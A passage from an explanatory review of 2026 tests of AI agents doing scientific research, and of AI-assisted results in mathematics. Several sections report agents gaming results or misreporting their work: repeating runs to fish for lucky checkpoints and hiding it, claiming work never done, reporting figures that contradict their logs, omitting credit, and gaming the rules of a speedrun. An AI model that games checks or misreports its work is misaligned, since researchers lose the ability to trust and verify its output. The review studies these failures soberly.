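| Two constructed disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Overall, accuracy fell from 87% to about chance. The researchers conclude that on these disputes the model behaved as if it were remembering the answer rather than judging the explanations. Relativity was the exception, and they think the model recognised its formula, which has the form 1/√(1 − v²) whatever the symbols are called.

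The constructed disputes are a problem for this interpretation. The model can't have remembered who won a dispute that never took place, but replacing the names lowered its accuracy on these even more, from 83% to 25%. The replacement must therefore have done something besides blocking memory. It may have made the explanations harder to understand, as it did for the students who failed to recognise the boiling point of water when a story called temperature "intelligence". The paper mentions earlier evidence that changing names affects models' accuracy even in school arithmetic.

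The average also hides large differences between the disputes. Excluding the relativity dispute, the model was right in only about 35% of the trials with replaced names. This is worse than guessing, but 48 trials are too few to support a firm conclusion. The experiment used one fairly small model, and the researchers do not claim that the result applies beyond these five disputes.

### Inventing a world

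If researchers make up the laws themselves, there is no published answer for a model to recall. Zytkow and Zytkow tested people this way, using their goblins and gremlins. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the British government research funder ARIA, tests AI in five simulated worlds loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth.

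An agent system called Albert uses three to six simulated instruments to explore each world. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses and experiments, a second chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours pass.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and four of the five in the cause-and-effect world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two in chemistry but all five in cause and effect. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Scores rose substantially over the six months before the test, and newer models have come out since.

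These results show that models can use experiments to find at least some rules they have not read about. However, the scoring is generous, because Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not subtract points for false rules. They also worry that if AI models help build the worlds, the rules may be easy for models to guess.

Keeping the answers secret took some work even in an invented world. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha regard this as sensible, since old logs are useful evidence, but they had to isolate each run from the others so that agents would discover results rather than look them up.

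Completely unfamiliar laws also leave out the familiar but wrong theories that made many real discoveries difficult. Kepler had to give up circular orbits, and Dunbar's students had to stop looking for a gene that switched an enzyme on. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tests this difficulty by making small changes to well-known laws. In normal gravity, doubling the distance between two objects reduces the force between them to a quarter, but in one altered world it reduces the force to about a fifth, because the exponent on distance is 2.3 instead of 2. The agent gets a table of observations with neutral names and has to find the law.

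A familiar law is a reasonable first guess, so the agent needs enough evidence to abandon it. Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

odds on the altered law after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data under the altered law ÷ probability of the data under the familiar law).

If the agent starts by thinking the familiar law is 1,000 times as likely as the altered one, it should favor the altered law only once the data are more than 1,000 times as probable under that law. In the real world, a strong preference for established laws is usually an advantage.

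Chauhan planned 60 trials, half with familiar laws and half with altered ones, and had graded 22 when the paper appeared. In the 20 with altered laws, an agent based on Claude Code found the true law five times and predicted new data well eight times, often in different trials. With altered gravity, the agent found the right power in four trials out of five, but only one of its five laws predicted the orbits accurately over a long period, perhaps because small errors in other numbers built up. With altered air resistance, all five laws predicted well, but only one was right.

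In one of the trials with air resistance, the true force depended on speed to the power of 1.6. The agent's own analysis gave about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law, with a power of 1, because that was simpler. The familiar law was still accurate enough to pass the prediction test, so a test that checks only predictions would have counted this trial as a success. Yet the agent had found the right idea and rejected it, much as Einstein did in Zurich.

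Only two trials with familiar laws had been graded, so the study cannot yet show how much a law's unfamiliarity reduces success. Agents may also have failed because some observations contained too little information to tell the two laws apart. One set of worlds contained a simple conserved quantity that Chauhan had not intended. Several agents found it, which spoiled the comparison, so Chauhan draws no conclusions about familiar laws from those worlds.

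### Can language models make conceptual leaps?

Inventing general relativity is a much larger leap than changing a power from 2 to 2.3, and some researchers think language models can't make leaps of that size. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued this in 2025 in *The Einstein AI model*. He recalls getting top marks at school and then finding that he was a mediocre researcher, because he was good at predicting what examiners wanted and bad at questioning what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are training models to be the same kind of student. Developers train them to reproduce their training data and please their users, whereas Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything he had been taught.

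In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a famous move that no expert expected, but Wolf considers even this a good answer to a question set by the rules of Go. He thinks the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent Go. By this standard, proving a famous conjecture would also fall short, and Wolf already expected AI to produce some very elegant proofs.

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning in *LLMs can't jump*. Deduction works out the consequences of given assumptions, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but cannot do the abduction needed for scientific invention.

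Zahavy's main example is general relativity. He argues that induction could not have produced it, because Newton's predictions were almost all accurate. The one known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had no reason to replace Newton's theory. Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, since deduction needs assumptions to start from. According to Zahavy, Einstein got his central assumption by imagining how it would feel to fall or to accelerate. A language model has no such physical experience, so Zahavy proposes giving AI systems realistic simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

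The argument works well against a system that only fits formulas to measurements, but less well against a language model, which also learns from physicists' arguments. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. This conflict was an important part of Einstein's motivation. Zahavy also thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and could find the mistake that delayed him for more than two years.

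Books contain many descriptions of falling and of riding in lifts, and Zahavy presents no experiment showing that reading them is not enough to arrive at the assumptions themselves. Hla's model did badly even when it was given the lift example, but it was too weak to settle the question. Zahavy limits the proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences, and suggests that mathematicians' leaps may have a different basis.

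An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues offers some support for the sceptics. As 张 describes it, they gave an orbit-predicting model data from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law for each system instead of one law for all of them. But Chauhan's agent usually found the right exponent when gravity was altered, perhaps because it could write programs to compare possible formulas. The orbit model's failure may therefore be better evidence about models that learn to predict orbits than about language models with tools.

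Rowstron and Chadha doubt that models can't go against accepted ideas, and want experiments that could settle the question. Chauhan's gravity results slightly support their view, since the agent rejected one of the best-known laws in physics when the data contradicted it. However, the agent only had to change a number in a formula, not think of a new concept.

Recent mathematics is stronger evidence. Wolf wrote in 2025 that language models had not created any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but this is no longer true. Mullainathan considers the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance because it introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the literature. Einstein relied on existing mathematics too, so a result that combines known ideas isn't necessarily minor.

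The disagreement is partly about how large a leap the test should require. Wolf estimates that science has one or two paradigm shifts a year, so almost no working scientist would pass his test. An AI system that never produced a paradigm shift could still do a large share of ordinary research. Wolf would reply that these shifts account for most of the progress in a century. That may be true, but many of them depended on ordinary work such as Tycho's observations.

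Wolf also suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data, to see whether it starts producing the right questions. Testers could use the strongest available models and real science, without removing a century of knowledge or disguising anything. Discoveries that are new enough are hard to find, because anything researchers publish soon ends up in models' training data.

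## AI agents set to recent and unpublished research

In January 2026, researchers published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for training language models. A model attempts a problem and then sees feedback on its attempt, such as an error message. Training makes the answers the model gives without the feedback more like those it gives with the feedback.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper in training, so Epoch AI could test whether they would invent something as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of this test, which Epoch calls InnovationEval. Each agent had 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, and no internet access. Epoch supplied the problem, a strong existing method to beat and a way to measure success. Each agent had to come up with an idea, write the code,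 run the experiments and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar running times and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, too little to count as an improvement.

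SDPO is a demanding standard because its inventors published it after it worked, and most human attempts to invent a training method probably achieve less. The test measures how far agents are from producing a successful paper. That gap is larger than the gap between agents and what a typical researcher achieves in a typical month.

### Agents that already knew the method

By the time Epoch finished its write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models could recall some of its details, so they no longer had to discover the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its own write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. The idea it then presented as its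 main new one contributed little to its score.

Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Neither this run nor the newer models matched the original result.

Knowing the idea was therefore not enough, because carrying it out is a separate obstacle. For example, an agent with a 1 in 50 chance of thinking of an idea and a 1 in 4 chance of making it work would succeed in one attempt out of 200. If somebody told it the idea, its chance would rise to 1 in 4, but it would still usually fail. A test that withholds the idea measures only the combined 1 in 200, so it can't show which step needs more work. InnovationEval covers a single discovery so far, which is too little to estimate either probability.

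Some of the difficulty may come from the paper rather than the agent, since papers leave out tacit knowledge their authors relied on. In the 2025 speedrun experiment, too, o3-mini achieved less than half of the improvement after reading a description of what to change.

### Inflated write-ups

Sol and Fable 5 both made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so a lucky run could make a useless method look good. The best of ten runs of the same method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5's notes described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

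The write-ups also described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them, even where the agents' reasoning showed they knew about it. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, Epoch's researchers had to check every result by hand, which offsets much of the time an agent might save.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used finished but unpublished papers to keep the answers out of the model's training data. They gave an agent a paper's main research question and asked one or more of the paper's authors to review the agent's work as if for a conference, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent can use the internet freely because the answer isn't there.

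They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as TabPFN, is given data unlike what it was built for. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising routes. Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for GPUs.

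The reviewers had no doubt about rejecting both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped these ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. For the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. For TabPFN, the agent rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours, then argued that no detector of this kind could work and spent most of the remaining time supporting that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap".

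A small test often misses a real effect, so an agent that drops every approach after one failure will drop good ones too. Kepler and Einstein also rejected correct answers because of bad checks, but they later returned to those answers.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that Kirgis and colleagues had set up to follow the conference's review form. In about 15 rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

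The agents could handle the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents did misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

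To test whether the software around the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes. Its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution. It also had the opposite problem with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

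Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative conclusion. Some of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they write that they would like people who disagree with them to help run future tests.

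Blind review also has problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that a conference accepts. The reviewers in the shadow evaluation knew the question far better than an ordinary referee would. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and most of the other material, so other experts can check the verdicts. The scores were so low that a moderate bias would probably not have changed the decision.

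### Follow-up papers for working scientists

A larger test also used unpublished questions but replaced the human reviewers. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. One follow-up was to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its results become useless. For each follow-up, the scientist listed conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. For each problem, they had the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions.

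None of the 135 submissions met every condition for integrity, completeness and scientific success, and 114 failed on integrity alone. Among those, 90 had a paper that did not match its code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded results, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done. Many had more than one of these faults.

An agent could meet most of the conditions and still score zero, because missing one was enough to fail. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions specific to each problem. An agent that met each of 20 conditions 84% of the time, independently, would meet all 20 in about 3% of its papers. If scientific success required 90% of the conditions instead of all of them, Astra would pass on four of its 15 papers. But in 83 of the 135 submissions, the agent missed the scientific targets themselves.

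Astra graded every submission four times, including its own, so its lead over the other agents may partly reflect a bias towards its own work. It could also have wrongly failed some good papers. Some integrity failures may be honest mistakes, since human researchers also publish papers that do not quite match their code. It would help to know how many published papers by human scientists would pass the same check.

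Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but accidentally left four of them out of the schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything was finished, but based it on the schedule instead of the plan, so the program showed 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent relied on that result from then on.

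In 34 of the 64, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote this down as a limitation instead of trying again, even though it had no time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed its targets and did worse than the existing method on three new materials, then started writing the paper. Lee and colleagues found no sign that an agent did better on the problems where it worked longer.

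### Speedruns with a fixed score

Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the company Prime Intellect tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930.

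The agents had concentrated on changes that other contestants had already published, so Prime Intellect cut off the internet in its next trial. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models. The runs started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was by then 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the starting program and the record. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. These figures are from each model's best run, and Prime Intellect gave extra time to runs that looked promising after a day.

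None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, so most of the results were rediscoveries. The models mostly found the same ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or mistook a crash caused by their own code for a failure of the idea. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retested rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began trying pairs of changes that made results worse individually but improved them together. Opus 4.8 would have benefited from similar persistence in the shadow evaluation.

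GPT-5.5 needed more than 3,200 steps without the internet, although it had needed fewer than 2,990 in the earlier trial. Seeing other people's solutions probably explains part of this difference. But its best run without the internet used about 210 GPU-hours (1.1 days on eight GPUs), while the two agents in the earlier trial shared about 14,000. The starting program may also have differed.

Prime Intellect also guarded against lucky results. An agent had to train its program eight times with random settings that it could not choose, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would reach about once in 1,000 tries. A rule like this would have stopped the fishing for lucky results that Epoch found in InnovationEval.

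In a similar contest, people compete to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible on CIFAR, a standard collection of pictures. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable cut the best known training time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828 by shrinking the data during training. This was a small discovery. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not improve on the record. Fable also broke the intent of the rules in several ways, some knowingly, and people had to go through its solution to separate the real gain from the rest.

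Fable 5 came first in Prime Intellect's trial but achieved almost nothing in InnovationEval, where Sol did better. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have affected one test more than the other. The tasks also differ. In the speedrun, many small improvements add up, and the agent can test each one soon after thinking of it. SDPO is one larger idea that may show no benefit until most of it is working, which would explain why Fable 5.1 abandoned it after a few bad experiments.

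### Scientists' ratings of AI ideas

If agents usually fail while carrying out their ideas, the ideas themselves might still be good. To test this, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper set out to solve, and 26 models proposed hypotheses to solve it. The papers' authors then rated five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

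The scientists cared most about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true, which predicted the ideas they would pursue more than twice as strongly as novelty or feasibility did. They were also more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas less novel. Authors who review an agent's work on their own question may have the same preference, which is a reason to take the possible bias in shadow evaluations seriously.

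Models that reason before answering proposed hypotheses about as varied as the authors' own, while other models' hypotheses were more alike. But every model was much less likely than the authors to propose that an expected effect does not exist. Such hypotheses appeared in only 0.8% of papers. In about nine out of ten cases where an author had proposed one, none of the models did.

Language models were also poor judges of the ideas. Their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists', and they scored nearly everything as fairly good. One model rated AI hypotheses 6.7 out of 9 for novelty on average, compared with 4.4 for the authors' own. The judges were mostly models from 2025, and newer ones may be better. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluation were harsher, but both papers they read were bad, so the evaluation doesn't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

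Nobody tested the hypotheses in this survey, so the ratings show only how promising they looked. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier study in which AI ideas lost most of their apparent novelty once somebody carried them out. The puzzles came from finished papers, so although Bao and colleagues removed any text that closely resembled the papers' hypotheses, a scientist had already found each puzzle worth studying and managed to write a paper about it.

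### How the tests differ

| Test | Size | Who judged | Budget | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | One published method | A program, with Epoch's staff checking the claims | 3,000 GPU-hours per agent | GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which knew the answer |
| Shadow evaluation | Two unpublished papers | The papers' authors, who knew that an AI had done the work | Six days and $3,000, plus GPUs | Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol on one paper |
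| Into the Unknown | 15 problems, 135 submissions | GPT-6 Astra, using scientists' conditions | No time limit; eight GPUs for six of the problems | GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 |
| Prime Intellect's second trial | One task, 153 runs | A program | Over eight days on eight GPUs for the longest run | Fable 5 and Opus 5 |
| Survey of AI ideas | 25,139 sets of ratings | The authors of the original papers | None, since nobody carried out the ideas | 26 models, 19 of them without extended reasoning |

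Tests that leave more of the research to the agent tend to have fewer cases, because experts need days to judge an open-ended paper. The speedruns have many runs and an objective score, but they all address one problem that somebody else framed. No single test here is strong evidence about research in general. The more convincing evidence is that agents in different fields, assessed by different judges, gave up on ideas too early and accepted their own work too easily.

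Budgets don't explain much of the failure. The research for SDPO and the two NeurIPS papers probably took far longer than the agents' attempts, but Opus 4.8 left most of its money unspent and the agents in *Into the Unknown* had no time limit.

### What newer models do better

The clearest improvement is that newer models report their own work more accurately. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 claimed work it had not done in 11 of its 15 papers, while its successor Opus 5.5 did so in two. Papers with numbers that contradicted the evidence fell from 14 to five. GPT-5.6 Sol made false claims in four papers and reported contradictory numbers in three, while GPT-6 Astra made false claims in one and reported no contradictory numbers. Astra passed every integrity condition on 11 papers. But Astra judged all the papers, including its own, so the improvement between the two Claude models is safer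 evidence. Accurate numbers also don't guarantee proper credit, since Astra left SDPO out of its write-up.

Newer models are also better at persisting with an idea, at least when they have a score to improve. Opus 5 closed more of the gap to the human speedrun record than Opus 4.8 did, partly by returning to a setting it had already tried and finding a new best result there. The shadow evaluation mainly tested Opus 4.8, so it may understate what current agents can do.

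The change is smaller on open-ended work. Astra came closer to meeting the scientists' conditions than any other agent but never met them all. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models still reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

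## Results that AI has discovered outside tests

AI agents have mostly failed at the open-ended projects researchers gave them, but in 2026 AI models solved a series of open problems in mathematics and computer science, including some of the most famous. Nearly all of these problems were precisely stated and had been open for years or decades. Mathematicians had therefore already chosen and framed them, and the models mostly had to search for solutions.

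One of the first was a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of the right size gives many such pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May an unreleased OpenAI model proved that some arrangements do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), nine mathematicians outside the company verified the proof.

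### The Jacobian conjecture

Seen from above, any short stretch of a multi-storey car park's spiral ramp covers its own patch of ground, but the ramp one floor up covers the same patch. You can therefore work out where a car is on the ramp from its position on the ground plan only if you already know roughly which floor it is on.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. These are rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant is a quantity that depends on how fast each output changes with each input. Where it isn't zero, you can work back from output to input if you know roughly where you started. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, you can always work back, even without knowing roughly where you started.

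On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that this is false. *Monash Lens* took the headline of its article, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, from his post. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the answer, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The answer is a map that takes three numbers x, y and z and returns three others:

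first output = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second output = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third output = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so that output doesn't determine a single input. For the second input, for example, the third coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the other coordinates in a few minutes, and the determinant takes a little longer. Ramos and colleagues, among others, had computer-checked versions within a day.

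Finding the map is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have terms of degree up to 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao says the example looks like "a massive miracle" when written out this way, and that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

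Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, and Tao published a simplified version on 21 July. It starts with the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. This map sends three different pairs of polynomials to the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of the three roots can go to the linear factor.

If the cubic changes slightly, though, each root moves only slightly. Someone who knows roughly what the linear factor was can still tell which root belongs to it, as long as the quadratic doesn't share that root. So one can work back from the cubic to its factors near any one pair, but not in general, and the conjecture rules out that combination.

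This map still involves too many numbers. A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, and a cubic has four. Tao fixes the scale of the factors and keeps only a three-dimensional slice of the cubics. The slice is hard to choose because the matching set of factors must also be ordinary three-dimensional space, possibly after a change of coordinates. There are essentially three types of slice, and only one of them works. Tao can confirm this by calculation but does not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. Writing the result in suitable coordinates gives Fable's map.

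An AI system helped to find a result that mathematicians had missed for 87 years. People verified it almost at once and partly understood it within about a day, but they still don't understand it fully. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties of the map to explain which terms appear in it, but not their coefficients. Tao's construction also produces the coefficients, but only through the step that he can't fully explain.

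Tao's account is also a polished explanation, and Fable may have reached the result by a different route. A reader who starts with the three ways of factoring a cubic might easily conclude that somebody should have thought of the result decades ago. The conjecture is still open for maps with two inputs and two outputs.

### The August result on the Riemann zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it equals zero) lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie on the line, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that figure to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a survey of discovery data from August 2026, calls this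 "Anthropic's Riemann result", but it is not a proof of the hypothesis.

Even 100% would not have been enough to prove the hypothesis, because it allows no exceptions. For example, the share of whole numbers that are not perfect squares approaches 100% as the numbers get larger, but there are still infinitely many squares.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 helper agents. Two developed the main ideas, and 13 others contributed to them. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. Anthropic's annotated transcript, *How the one-half result was found*, follows one helper for three and a half hours. The helper found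 that the approach in its instructions did not work, then used the same mathematical object to reach a result by a route the instructions had not suggested.

As with belief propagation, the new bound drew on work already in print, combining a recent series of papers by four mathematicians with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

Sumner's other messages were mostly encouragement, such as "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism, and says that a similar prompt helped with the Jacobian conjecture. This is plausible, since agents in tests often give up too early. But the second attempt also went much deeper than the first, and that alone may explain its better result. According to the paper, which lists Claude (2026) as the author, Sumner "guided the investigation", which suggests a larger role.

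Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios (*AI is changing math*, 2026) that the result showed AI doing interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". Claude did a little of the work of choosing a problem, because it moved from a question it could not answer to one it could. But it did not have to think of that question, because mathematicians had been raising this bound for decades.

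The work still needed mathematicians, even though none was at the keyboard. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper. Claude and another employee also produced a version in Lean that a computer could check.

### The October results

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most were each a single agent's response to a single prompt. Fortnow (2026) wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

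Anthropic's results on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that sum to zero, and on shortest paths appeared in the same week. The best methods had needed about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for shortest paths, and many researchers believed that no method could have a smaller exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model found the original proof, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it.

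For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the steps, even if we ignore the extra work in each step. The result matters more for theory. According to notes on Computational Complexity, each of the two problems has about 15 to 20 others that are equally hard in this sense, so a smaller exponent for one problem gives smaller exponents for the rest of its group.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time, was refuted later in the month. Anthropic reports that its model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, while producing 14 million tokens of text. Staff then worked with Claude to make the paper clearer, but the site that hosts it labels it "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound.

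OpenAI described its new manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are to study the refutation with the theorist Ryan Williams. Others were faster, and by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that aimed for clarity rather than the fastest algorithm. Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, recommends starting with O'Donnell's version to understand the result. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

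The models discovered the result, and within days people had made it much easier to learn. Mathematicians have often done the same for each other's results. Fortnow points out on the Computational Complexity blog that human proofs are also hard to read at first. He gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs, for which Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof. His colleague Noam Nisan once told him that a badly written proof leads to better understanding, because readers have to work out the details themselves. Fortnow doesn't accept this as an excuse for writing badly, but it fits the finding that students understand more if they try a problem before the lesson.

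### The November proofs

In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on problems without special structure. Its research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote on his blog that Lean had checked the proof and that human experts had read and understood it.

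The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is nowhere near that stage. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his account, he began in an easier setting, then moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude suggested a key step towards the end. According to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Claude's main contribution was a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. So a specialist chose the direction of the search, whereas in August Claude had made most of the mathematical choices.

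The check took about a day. It had to establish both that each step was valid and that the proof proved the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Claude had completed one of these two programs, according to Huxiu, but checkers that other people had written in different programming languages also accepted the proof.

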